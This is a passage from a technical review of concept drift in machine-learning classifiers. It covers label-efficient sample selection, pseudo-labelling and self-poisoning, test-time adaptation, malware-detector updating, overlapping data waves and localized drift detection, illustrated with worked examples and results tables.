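| Furthest from any labelled app | 92.1 | 43.1 | 75.3 |
| Combined score | 93.0 | 44.6 | 77.0 |

The combined score adds up three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

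score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels, and the distance is measured to the nearest labelled app. With only two labels, the margin is 2 · confidence − 1, so after rescaling it equals the confidence. The formula therefore uses two criteria, confidence and distance, and counts confidence twice. The distance criterion can select an unfamiliar app even if the model is confident about it. It doesn't help when the correct labels of familiar inputs change, as in the region above 0.9, so people still need to label some randomly chosen inputs.

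Either criterion alone came within two points of the combined score, so using any reasonable criterion mattered far more than which one. But the 40-point lead over random choice on LAMDA is surprisingly large. In most years, 400 random apps from that dataset would include at least 150 malicious ones, and the model should have learned a good deal from them. Another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on so large a gap.

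CITADEL's 35-point lead over the method of Chen and colleagues on LAMDA is also weak evidence that it selects apps better. With 400 labels a month, CITADEL scored 77.7% there against 43.0%, but on API Graph it led by only 93.5% to 92.4%. On LAMDA, the older method caught nearly all malware but also flagged 90% of harmless apps. Given the share of malware in each year, a rule that called every app malicious would have an average F1 of about 48%. A linear classifier with uncertainty sampling failed in the same way, with 92% false alarms, so something other than the choice of apps probably went wrong with these baselines. CITADEL is clearly faster, though. On 100,000 apps, one round of training and one of retraining took 96 seconds, compared with 2,312 for the older method.

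The gap between careful and random choice was much smaller in a broader comparison. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (March 2026), Minnei, Manca and colleagues tested eight selection methods on Android apps in quarterly batches from January 2020 to June 2022, and seven on Windows programs in monthly batches from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the F1 of a random forest, in per cent, with the alarm threshold set so that 1% of harmless programs are flagged. "Uncertain" means the examples with the least certain predictions, measured by entropy.

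| Share labelled | Android, random | Android, uncertain | Android, BADGE | Windows, random | Windows, uncertain | Windows, BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| 1% | 78.0 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2% | 80.1 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 81.4 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
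| All | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

On the Windows data, random choice beat uncertainty sampling by eight points at a budget of 1% and by ten at 2%, but lost by four at 10%. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a very small set of uncertain examples can be unrepresentative, with too many outliers or examples of the more common class. A method that picked the examples furthest from those already chosen did even worse. At 1%, its F1 on the Windows data was 64.8%, below that of the forest that never retrained.

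BADGE did best overall because it picks uncertain examples that differ from one another. For each example, it computes how a gradient step on the predicted label would change the model. A confident prediction gives a step close to zero. BADGE then picks examples whose steps are large and point in different directions, which avoids selecting 50 near-copies of the same program. It beat random choice at every budget on both datasets, though by only half a point on Windows at the 2% budget.

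The Android test labeled about as many apps as CITADEL's tests did, since 10% of the new apps is about 460 a month. With the forest, random choice still came within about three points of the best method, compared with gaps of 13 to 41 points in CITADEL's tests. One likely reason is that the forest had less room to improve. Its F1 was 78.1% without any updates, while CITADEL without new labels had 67.2% on API Graph and 30.9% on LAMDA. The Android paper gives the training period as 2017 to 2021, which overlaps the test period. If those dates are correct, the scores without updates are too high and the measured benefit of new labels is too low.

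With 10% of the labels, the best methods came within about two points of full labelling. For a linear classifier on the Android data, BADGE scored slightly higher than full labelling, 86.3% against 85.4%. Minnei and colleagues describe this as reducing labelling by up to 90%. The remaining labelling can still be far too much for a real team. A tenth of the Windows programs is about 6,250 a month, which would take a team that reviews 80 a day about 78 days. Labelling 1% would take about eight days, but in that range plain uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice.

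### Who supplies the labels?

All of these malware experiments replay old datasets and reveal a stored label as soon as the system requests it. In McFadden and colleagues' study, an app's label depends on how many antivirus programs flagged it. Haque and colleagues point out that vendors can take weeks to agree on new malware, and analysts can also make mistakes. The scores therefore show how much a given number of immediate labels helps, and the benefit should be somewhat smaller in real deployments.

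A language model could replace some human labeling, especially of text. Given a written definition of spam, it can label a message within seconds, so the budget is no longer the main limit and the model's error rate matters more. Suppose 10% of messages are spam and the model mislabels 5% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages. Of every 1,000 messages, it correctly labels 95 as spam but also labels 45 legitimate ones as spam, so almost a third of its spam labels are wrong.

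Random labeling errors mostly average out over a large training set, but the classifier learns a wrong rule from errors concentrated on one kind of message. Drift makes concentrated errors more likely, because both the classifier and the language model may mislabel a new style of spam. An error rate measured on last year's mail may no longer hold, so people have to label a random sample of current mail to measure it again. With a sample of 200 messages, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

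People can use the rest of their labeling budget for messages where the classifier and the language model disagree. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe disagreement between models as an established way to choose examples. This method misses messages on which both models make the same mistake, so the random sample has to include messages where they agree.

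## Can a model rely on its own confidence to update itself?

A classifier can stay confident after the correct labels have changed, so its confident predictions are not reliably right. If they were, the classifier could train on them, and people would have to label very little.

### Calibration before and after drift

Suppose labels near the boundary are noisy, and the chance that an input is positive follows the logistic curve used earlier, with w = 20 and b = −10. A model that has learned this curve exactly is perfectly calibrated. If the midpoint of the true curve then moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the frozen model still computes the same confidence for every input, but that confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

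| Model's confidence | Right before drift (%) | Positive predictions right after drift (%) | Negative predictions right after drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 60 | 17 | 92 |
| 70–90% | 81 | 39 | 97 |
| 90–99% | 96 | 78 | 99 |
| Above 99% | 99.8 | 98.7 | Over 99.9 |

Average confidence stays at 93%, while accuracy falls from 93% to 89%. All the extra errors are false positives. Positive predictions made at 70–90% confidence are now wrong more often than right. Pooling positive and negative predictions would give an accuracy of 68% in that confidence range and understate the problem.

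Trained models can also be overconfident for other reasons. Alam and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on the API Graph malware data and found that XGBoost, which works much like LightGBM, was clearly overconfident. Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels, reduced the gap. For example, a blend of 70% harmless and 30% malicious gets the label 0.3.

### Confidence as an alarm

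A change in the inputs often alters a model's confidence. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, used this to build a drift detector that needs no labels. It stores the model's confidence on examples where the model works well, then compares those values with the model's confidence on each new window of data, using a standard statistical test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov.

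In one experiment, a classifier trained on small photographs of nine kinds of object was then given images of cats, which it had never seen. When cats made up 4% of the images, the confidence values had hardly changed. From 7%, the detector detected the cats in at least half of the runs. The classifier had no "cat" label, so by then it was wrong on at least 7% of the images.

Confidence can also rise when the inputs change, so a detector should look for rises as well as falls. Ackerman and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a classifier recognised a picture of a panda with about 60% confidence, then called it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence after someone added noise.

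The simulations kept the proportions of the familiar classes constant, so they don't show how often a change in those proportions would cause an alarm. If a model is usually more confident about harmless apps than about malware, a month with more malware lowers its average confidence even if each kind of app looks the same as before.

### Rejecting doubtful cases

A system can also decline to decide individual cases. Alam and colleagues describe two malware detectors of this kind, Transcend and its successor Transcendent, which send doubtful programs to an expert. Both use a conformal evaluator, which measures how unusual a new program is compared with known members of its predicted class:

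p = share of known examples in the class that are at least as unusual as the new one

If only 4 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.004 and the system can reject the "harmless" label, however confident the classifier is. The classifier's probabilities for the two labels must add up to 100%, so one label gets at least 50% even when the app is unlike anything in the training set. But the app's p-values can be low for both labels.

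Rejection prevents some wrong decisions, but it doesn't update the model, and each rejected program takes up an analyst's time. It also misses inputs that look familiar but whose correct label has changed.

### Training on pseudo-labels

Self-training uses the model's confident predictions to update it:

1. The current model predicts a label for each new example.
2. The system keeps the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 90%, and treats them as true labels.
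3. It trains a new model on these pseudo-labels, often together with older examples that people have labelled.
4. The new model replaces the old one and labels the next batch.

Suppose each batch yields 1,000 pseudo-labels. If 95% are right before a drift and only 70% after it, the number of wrong labels in the next training set rises from 50 to 300. Adding 1,000 correctly labelled old examples would then reduce the share of wrong labels from 30% to 15%, provided the old labels are still valid.

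These errors don't average out, because they come from the model's own rule and are concentrated where that rule is wrong. The new model learns the same mistakes and may become more confident in them. More of them then pass the confidence threshold in the next round.

A stricter confidence threshold helps if the errors lie near the boundary. In the table above, positive predictions made at 90–99% confidence are right 78% of the time after the drift, and those above 99% are right 98.7% of the time. A stricter threshold does harm if the model is confidently wrong, as in the earlier example where every input above 0.9 becomes negative. In that example, 20% of the model's positive pseudo-labels are wrong without a threshold, 26% with a threshold of 90%, and 37% with a threshold of 99%. The share rises because the threshold removes correct labels near the boundary and keeps all the wrong ones.

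### Why small steps can succeed where one jump fails

Self-training can follow a moving concept if the classes form separate groups that move slowly. Suppose negative inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and positive ones between 0.6 and 0.8. The learning algorithm puts the cut-off in the middle of the gap, at 0.5. Each month, both groups move up by 0.08. After the first month, the negatives reach only 0.48, so the old cut-off still labels every example correctly. A model trained on those pseudo-labels puts its cut-off at 0.58, which also labels the next month's examples correctly.

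After five months, the negatives lie between 0.6 and 0.8, where the positives used to be. A model that has updated every month still makes no errors. The frozen model classifies every example as positive and gets half of them wrong. Self-training it only on the fifth month's data wouldn't help, because all the pseudo-labels would be positive.

If the groups moved by 0.15 a month, the first round would mislabel a quarter of the negatives. *Semi-supervised Drifted Stream Learning with Short Lookback* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes correcting such errors before training. The method computes the centre of each pseudo-labelled class, reassigns each example to the nearest centre, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. One pass would correct every label in this example, but the method works only if the classes still form distinct groups.

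In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested the step-by-step approach on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on yearbook portraits classified by gender. For the portraits, they trained on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935, adapted to unlabelled photos from 1935 to 1969, and tested on photos from 1969 to 1973. The table gives accuracy on the final data.

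| Method | Rotated digits (%) | Portraits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training one period at a time | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The last two methods used the same unlabelled images, so the order of the data made the difference. Small steps still didn't prevent all of the loss in accuracy. The original portrait model was about 98% accurate on photos from its own period.

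### What the theory assumes

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much one round of self-training can increase the loss. Their loss counts each misclassified example as 1 and each correct example that lies too close to the boundary as a fraction. It satisfies

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + sampling error

Here 1/R is the margin, the distance the model is trained to keep between the boundary and the examples. The symbol ρ is the furthest any example of a class has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed linear rule can reach on the new data.

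The result requires ρ to be smaller than the margin and class proportions to stay the same. It is useful only if some linear rule separates most examples at every stage. That rule may change over time, so the theory covers some real drift. Many related methods assume less change. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the usual setting as one where the inputs change but P(Y|X) stays fixed.

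If ρ is half the margin, the loss can grow fourfold in each round. Ignoring the other terms, a loss of 0.1% could reach 25.6% after four rounds. Kumar and colleagues constructed an example where the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. Under stronger assumptions, the loss doesn't grow. If each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud that moves slowly enough, and unlabelled data are unlimited, a model that starts close to the best rule can keep finding the best rule.

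Regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training labels too freely, is essential here. An unregularised model's predictions already match all of its own pseudo-labels, so training on them need not change the model. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on one version of the digit task and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits.

The theory also explains why self-training can fail on a change that looks gradual. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced upright digits with strongly rotated ones, a twentieth of the images at a time. Self-training in steps reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% for a single jump. The mixture changed slowly, but the rotated digits were far from the upright ones, with no intermediate images to connect them. Self-training therefore suits incremental drift better than gradual drift.

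Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows only linearly. After T steps with n unlabelled examples each, the error is at most of order

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where ε₀ is the original error and Δ is the average distance between successive distributions. They assume that neither the model's output nor the loss changes abruptly when the input or label changes slightly. For a fixed start and end, dividing the path into more steps makes each step smaller but adds more sampling error, so an intermediate number should be best. Their experiments on four datasets agreed, with the error first falling and then rising as T increased.

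This bound shows that the error from self-training doesn't have to grow exponentially, but not that self-training beats leaving the model frozen. By the same reasoning, a frozen model's error is at most of order ε₀ + TΔ, without the extra sampling error. The evidence that self-training helps comes from experiments and from cases like the moving groups, where the frozen model fails and the updated one doesn't.

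Later work tries to stop errors from building up. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that its method prevents this buildup entirely for two families of distributions, if successive distributions are close enough. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) models the drift as a continuous path. It reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits, though it may have divided the data differently from Kumar and colleagues. Its accuracy on the digits dropped most when the intermediate data were missing.

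### Self-poisoning in DroidEvolver

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, was an early attempt to work without human labels after initial training. It combined several linear models and updated them with pseudo-labels. Alam and colleagues recount that, in a 2021 analysis, Kan et al. tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps and found a sudden, severe drop in performance. The cause was self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own errors and then produces more of them.

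False alarms make up a larger share of a detector's malware labels when malware is rare. If a detector catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps, 8% of its malware labels are wrong when half of all apps are malicious, and 43% are wrong when a tenth are.

Kan et al. also proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++. It still deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

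### Adapting to every batch

Test-time adaptation updates a model on each batch of inputs as it makes predictions, without any true labels. Tent, one of the best-known methods, adjusts some of a neural network's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p · ln(p), summed over the labels

Tent updates a model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which pushes it towards more confident answers whether or not they are right. For example, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33.

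In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether such methods remain stable. They applied two kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, to photographs and slowly increased one while reducing the other. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, and the overall difficulty stayed constant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Usual test | Long test, easy | Long test, medium |
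|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| Recomputed batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 |

ETA, which lowers entropy while skipping uncertain and repetitive images, did very well on the usual test but collapsed on the medium version of the long test. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. It stayed stable with this network, but with a different type of network it scored 38.5% on the medium test, below the frozen model's 42.0%.

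RDumb runs ETA but resets the model to its original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, then starts adapting again. ETA gets most of its benefit within about 200 batches and declines more slowly afterwards, so each reset loses little accuracy. The exact interval isn't critical. In a separate tuning test, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

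Just recomputing the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch also beat several methods that changed its weights. This approach carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up.

CoTTA tries to stabilise training with two copies of the model. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights slowly follow the student's:

teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

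With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slowly updated teacher only delays collapse, because the student's errors gradually enter the teacher, which then gives the student worse labels.

With CoTTA's training objective alone, the student model was 27.3% accurate on one pass through a set of distorted images when the teacher model followed it, and 28.8% when the teacher stayed fixed. When the same sequence was repeated 20 times, accuracy was 7.9% with the teacher that followed the student and 31.3% with the fixed one. In a test of CoTTA, a teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions, but much worse over 100.

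A reset and a fixed teacher both work by keeping the model close to what it learned from true labels. Distorting a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so those labels stay valid in these experiments. If drift changed the correct labels, both methods would keep returning the model to an outdated rule.

### ADAPT

Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT to reduce self-poisoning in malware detectors. Each month it combines the original labelled data with newly pseudo-labelled examples, altered copies of the examples and mixup blends. It then fine-tunes the model if the model is a neural network, and retrains it otherwise.

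ADAPT uses separate confidence thresholds for malicious and harmless apps and adjusts them each month:

threshold = λ · average confidence + (1 − λ) · base threshold

The average covers only apps with that predicted label, and λ controls how quickly the threshold follows it. With λ = 0.5 and a base threshold of 0.70, the threshold for malware falls from 0.80 to 0.725 if average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The lower threshold means that malware that has changed can still enter the training set.

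On API Graph, the best base confidence thresholds for XGBoost were 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware. Malware often imitates harmless apps, so ADAPT requires high confidence before it accepts a prediction that an app is harmless. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware, so even a less confident malware prediction can be useful.

The table compares F1 scores in per cent. All columns except DroidEvolver++ use XGBoost.

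| Test data | Frozen | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android, 2013–2018 (API Graph) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows, 2020 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows, 2018 | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT improved on the frozen model every time, while DroidEvolver++ was always worse. On the two Android datasets, where drift did the most damage, ADAPT recovered about half as much performance as true labels would have on one and about a third as much on the other. It still missed 57% of the malware in the 2020–2021 data.

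ADAPT also becomes less reliable over time. On API Graph, XGBoost with ADAPT had an F1 of 83.7% in the first year of testing and 73.2% over the whole period. ADAPT increased the share of harmless apps flagged as malware from 1.0% to 2.3%, and wrong malware labels became especially common after about four years.

The method still used some new labels. Alam and colleagues chose its settings with labelled data from the months after the training period, except on the 2018 Windows data, where they reused settings from the other Windows dataset.

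A further experiment added 50 human labels a month. On the 2020–2021 Android data, F1 was 62.5% when people labelled random apps and 81.3% when they labelled the least certain ones. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised it only to 81.7%. On API Graph, the corresponding scores were 79.2%, 88.7% and 89.4%. There the pseudo-labels reduced missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6% but more than doubled false alarms, from 0.36% to 0.79%. Pseudo-labels therefore add little to F1 for a team that can label 50 well-chosen apps a month.

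### Mixing human labels and pseudo-labels

*Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) combines human labels with the model's own predictions, one example at a time. A person labels the example if the labelling budget allows and the model is uncertain. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction if it is confident enough, and skips the example if it isn't.

They tried seven rules for deciding what counts as confident enough. The simplest requires 95% confidence. Others become stricter when the model makes more errors on the examples that people have labelled. With c classes and an error estimate of ε, one of these rules requires a confidence of at least

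tanh(2 · (ε + 1/c))

With two classes, this is 83% if the error estimate is 10%, and 92% if the estimate is 30%. So a few human labels help control how many pseudo-labels the model uses.

The most striking result came from a stream of 9,324 emails, of which 1% were labeled by humans. A Hoeffding adaptive tree that used only those labels was less than 30% accurate, while the best combined method reached nearly 90%. But the task has only two labels, so the tree did worse than random guessing, and much of the 60-point gain comes from this unusually bad baseline.

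Elsewhere the results were mixed. With a randomised Hoeffding tree, the combined methods beat the best method without pseudo-labels in about 40% of comparisons with 1% of the labels and about 55% with 20%. On Forest Covertype with 1% of the labels, one of the rules reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of naive Bayes models from 58% without pseudo-labels to 7%. With half of the labels, pseudo-labels raised the same ensemble's accuracy from 62% to as much as 77%. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that pseudo-labels are less risky once the model has learned the class boundaries reasonably well.

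### When people still have to label

People have to supply labels when P(Y|X) changes without a visible change in the inputs. Hu and colleagues point out that pseudo-labels can't reveal such a change because the classifier assigns them by its old rule. On a simulated stream whose labels repeatedly reversed, a method that relied on pseudo-labels was 51.9% accurate, hardly better than guessing. CADM, which also used human labels for 20% of the examples, reached 86.9% with its best classifier.

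They also have to name new classes. Alam and colleagues trained a version of ADAPT to sort Windows programs into ten malware families and a harmless class, then tested it on families it had never seen. It classified 7% to 10% of these programs as harmless. It could only assign the rest to the wrong families, and self-training could not have added a new label.

Even where self-training works, a small random check can prevent a bad update. Before each retrain, people could label 30 pseudo-labelled examples chosen at random and discard the batch if four or more pseudo-labels are wrong. If 95% of the pseudo-labels are right, this rule discards the batch about 6% of the time. If only 70% are right, it accepts the batch less than 1% of the time. When a batch fails, the check also finds examples the model got confidently wrong, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss.

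## What happens when waves of new data overlap and replace one another?

Drift often replaces one concept with another, but data can also arrive in waves, in which data from one concept appears, grows and fades. For example, scammers may start a second campaign while the first is still running, and a third before either has ended. The classifier then faces several concepts at once, and some may end before it has learned them.

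### When one input has two right labels

Suppose a courier texts customers that a parcel is waiting, and scammers copy the message word for word. The courier sends 70% of these messages and the scammers send 30%. A filter that reads only the text has to treat them all alike. It is wrong 30% of the time if it lets them through and 70% of the time if it blocks them. A larger model or more training data can't bring the error on these messages below 30%, because nothing in the text shows who sent it.

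In general, suppose two live concepts give an input different labels, and the newer concept supplies a share w of the cases. Then

lowest possible error on such inputs = min(w, 1 − w)

The loss of overall accuracy depends on how many inputs the concepts label differently. If the boundary is at 0.5 in one wave and at 0.6 in the other, they label a tenth of all inputs differently, so any classifier loses at least 3 percentage points of accuracy on a 70/30 mix. If the newer wave's share rises steadily from 0 to 100%, a frozen model is wrong on half of those inputs, averaged over the transition. A model that switched to the new rule exactly halfway through would be wrong on a quarter of them. The error can be higher with more waves. If three waves hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the cases and each gives an input a different label, any classifier is wrong on at least 60% of such inputs.

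The limit falls if the maintainer adds an input that helps identify the wave, such as the sender's phone number. If this input identifies the right sender 90% of the time, a filter that follows it is wrong on 10% of the parcel messages instead of 30%. An input that is right only 70% of the time doesn't help, because assuming that every message comes from the courier works equally well.

Mixing data from before and after a drift can also make a problem look harder than it is, an effect Souza and colleagues call temporal overlap. In their illustration, two classes are easy to tell apart within each period, but the drift moves the first class to where the second used to be. Pooling the two periods makes about half of each class seem to overlap with the other. Splitting the data by date removes this overlap, but it doesn't work when both concepts are present on the same day.

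### A wave can end before the update is ready

Suppose a wave lasts 60 days. The maintainer collects examples for 15 days, the last labels arrive 20 days later, and testing and deployment take another 5. The updated model is ready on day 40 and is in use for only the last 20 days of the wave.

The table shows the effect of halving each delay. The last two columns give the share of the wave's cases that the updated model handles, one for a wave of constant size and the other for a wave that grows steadily until day 30 and then shrinks.

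| Delay halved | Model ready on day | Days left | Constant wave (%) | Growing and shrinking wave (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 33 | 22 |
| Deployment | 37.5 | 22.5 | 38 | 28 |
| Collection | 32.5 | 27.5 | 46 | 42 |
| Labels | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 20 | 40 | 67 | 78 |

Faster labeling helps most here because labeling causes the longest delay. Collecting data for a shorter time has a drawback, since a growing wave supplies few examples at first. The first 7.5 days provide only a quarter as many examples as the first 15.

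Now suppose a second wave starts on day 30 and also lasts 60 days. The model that goes into service on day 40 was trained on cases collected before day 15, before the second wave began. If the maintainer starts collecting again on day 30, a second update is ready on day 70. For the ten days before that, the first wave is over and the model in use still has not been trained on the second.

The two waves also share a limited supply of labels. If people can label only a fixed number of cases a day and the waves are equally large, half of the labels from days 30 to 45 go to the first wave. It would take until day 60 to collect as many second-wave labels as the first update had. The new model would then be ready on day 85, five days before the second wave ends.

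A team that can work on only one update at a time falls further behind. It can't start on the second wave until day 40, so that update is ready on day 80. If a third wave runs from day 60 to day 120, its update is ready on day 120, just as the wave ends. Starting each collection while the previous update is still in progress avoids this backlog.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) covers streams in which an example can have several labels at once. It finds that label delay is the least addressed of six problems that data streams pose, which also include changing distributions and the appearance of new labels.

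### How the usual methods misfire

Training on a window of recent data does not solve the problem of a 70/30 mix, because the latest thousand examples are as mixed as the next thousand will be. When the two waves label the same input differently, the model learns the majority label and misclassifies every such input from the smaller wave. The window theory described earlier assumes that the newest data come closest to a single current concept, but two concepts are current while the waves overlap.

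A drift alarm can sound too early to be useful. Suppose a detector picks up the extra errors when the new wave makes up 30% of cases, and the system trains a replacement on the latest data. On inputs where the old and new rules disagree, 70% of those labels still follow the old rule, so the replacement learns the old rule again and makes the same predictions as before.

Uncertainty sampling has a different problem. A well-calibrated model is 70% confident on the disputed inputs, so a rule that requests labels below 80% confidence keeps choosing them. More labels can show how the mix is changing, but they can't make those inputs easier to classify. Random sampling doesn't favor those inputs, but it finds few examples of a new wave. If the wave makes up 5% of cases, a random sample of 50 contains two or three examples of it on average, and about one sample in 13 contains none.

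Pseudo-labels apply the old rule to the new wave because the model that assigns them was trained before the wave began. *PTCL* (2025) reduces a related risk in networks that change over time, where true labels exist only for the final date. It gives pseudo-labels exponentially less weight the further their dates are from the final one. This helps if the old concept belongs to an earlier period, but it can't separate two concepts that apply on the same date.

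### New text generators and old ones

Some overlapping waves of data don't contradict each other. For example, a new text generator may come into use while people keep using the old one. A detector of machine-written text should label output from both as "machine-written", so the old examples are still correct and the maintainer should keep them.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of the old generator's text and 40% of the new one's. When the new generator produces 30% of all machine-written text, the detector catches 75% overall. The maintainer then replaces the training set with text from the new generator, and the retrained detector catches 90% of the new text but only 50% of the old. It now catches 62% overall, so retraining made it worse. These percentages are illustrative, and the real loss depends on how similar the generators' texts are.

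Labels for this task can also arrive much faster. A maintainer with access to the new generator can produce text with it on the day of its release and know the correct label immediately. If producing these samples takes one day and deployment takes five, a 60-day wave still has 54 days to run. The samples may not match what people actually produce, because users write different prompts and edit the results, so the maintainer still needs some examples from real use to check the detector.

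If a new generator writes passages that the detector can't tell from human ones, the 70/30 limit applies again. If people wrote 70% of such passages, flagging them all as machine-written would be wrong 70% of the time. Extra information about where a text came from, such as a record of its edits or a hidden statistical mark added by the generator, could fix this, but further training on the same inputs can't.

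The same reasoning applies to images. In either case, a maintainer should report the detection rate separately for each generator, because the average can stay high even when the detector misses most of the newest generator's output.

### Learning a short-lived concept from few labels

When labels are scarce, a model can learn more from each labelled example by training on it repeatedly. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tested this in *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*. Each time a new label arrived, their system updated the model with it, then trained the model again on up to 1,000 examples from a window of recently labelled ones. One version drew evenly from the window, another took nearly two-thirds of its draws from the newest quarter, and a third version repeated only the latest example.

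The experiments used 14 artificial streams and two classifiers, a Hoeffding adaptive tree and a simple model trained by gradient steps. The table gives average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Repeats for each new label | Tree, 1% labelled | Tree, 50% labelled | Gradient model, 1% labelled | Gradient model, 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
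| 10, favouring newer examples | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 100, favouring newer examples | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 1,000, favouring newer examples | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 100, latest example only | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Repeating examples helped the tree when labels were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. It helped more during drifts than in stable periods. Repeating only the latest example 100 times made the tree perform very badly because it overfitted to single examples.

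The gradient model's gains are larger but less convincing, because training on an example many times has much the same effect as taking a larger step. The model's kappa of 0.41 with half of all labels suggests that the original step was too small. Korycki and Krawczyk accept that changing the learning rate is an alternative for such models.

The window also has to shrink when labels are scarce. If people label 1% of a stream of 100,000 examples, a window of 1,000 labelled examples covers the whole stream, so it never drops old ones. With 1% of examples labelled and even sampling, the tree's kappa was 0.71 for a window of 100 and 0.53 for a window of 10,000. With half of the examples labelled, the larger window did better, with a kappa of 0.83 against 0.73 for the smaller one.

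To limit overfitting, Korycki and Krawczyk also ran two models side by side, one that trained repeatedly on its labels and one that used each label once. The system predicted with whichever model had made fewer recent errors. That choice depends on a good estimate of those errors, which is hard to get from a handful of labels.

In most of the streams, each "temporary" concept lasted for at least 150,000 examples and supplied about 1,500 labels or more at the 1% budget, because there were only two or three changes in 600,000 to 1.2 million examples. The old and new concepts overlapped for up to 100,000 examples during a transition, but no third concept arrived before it finished. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a wave supplies only a few dozen labels. With 1% random labelling, a wave of 100 examples has a 37% chance of getting no labels.

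### Watching each region separately

If waves affect different kinds of input, a separate drift detector for each region of the input space can find changes that a single detector tracking the overall error rate would miss. Suppose errors rise from 10% to 60% in a region that holds a tenth of all inputs. The overall error rate then rises only from 10% to 15%. With 1,000 stable examples and the ADWIN settings used earlier, a single detector would never find this change. A detector for that region would have only 100 stable examples to compare with, but it would raise an alarm after about 28 new examples from the region, or about 280 from the whole stream.

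Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*. They divided ordinary datasets into five clusters of similar examples and presented one cluster at a time, in rotation. Each cluster had its own ADWIN detector. The table shows average accuracy on three classification datasets for three of the 11 models, and how many examples the random forest used for retraining.

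| Strategy | Random forest (%) | Logistic regression (%) | XGBoost (%) | Examples used to retrain the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 75.4 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 0 |
| Retrained after every batch | 80.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 12,493 |
| One detector for all data | 77.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 1,649 |
| One detector per cluster | 78.6 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 3,933 |

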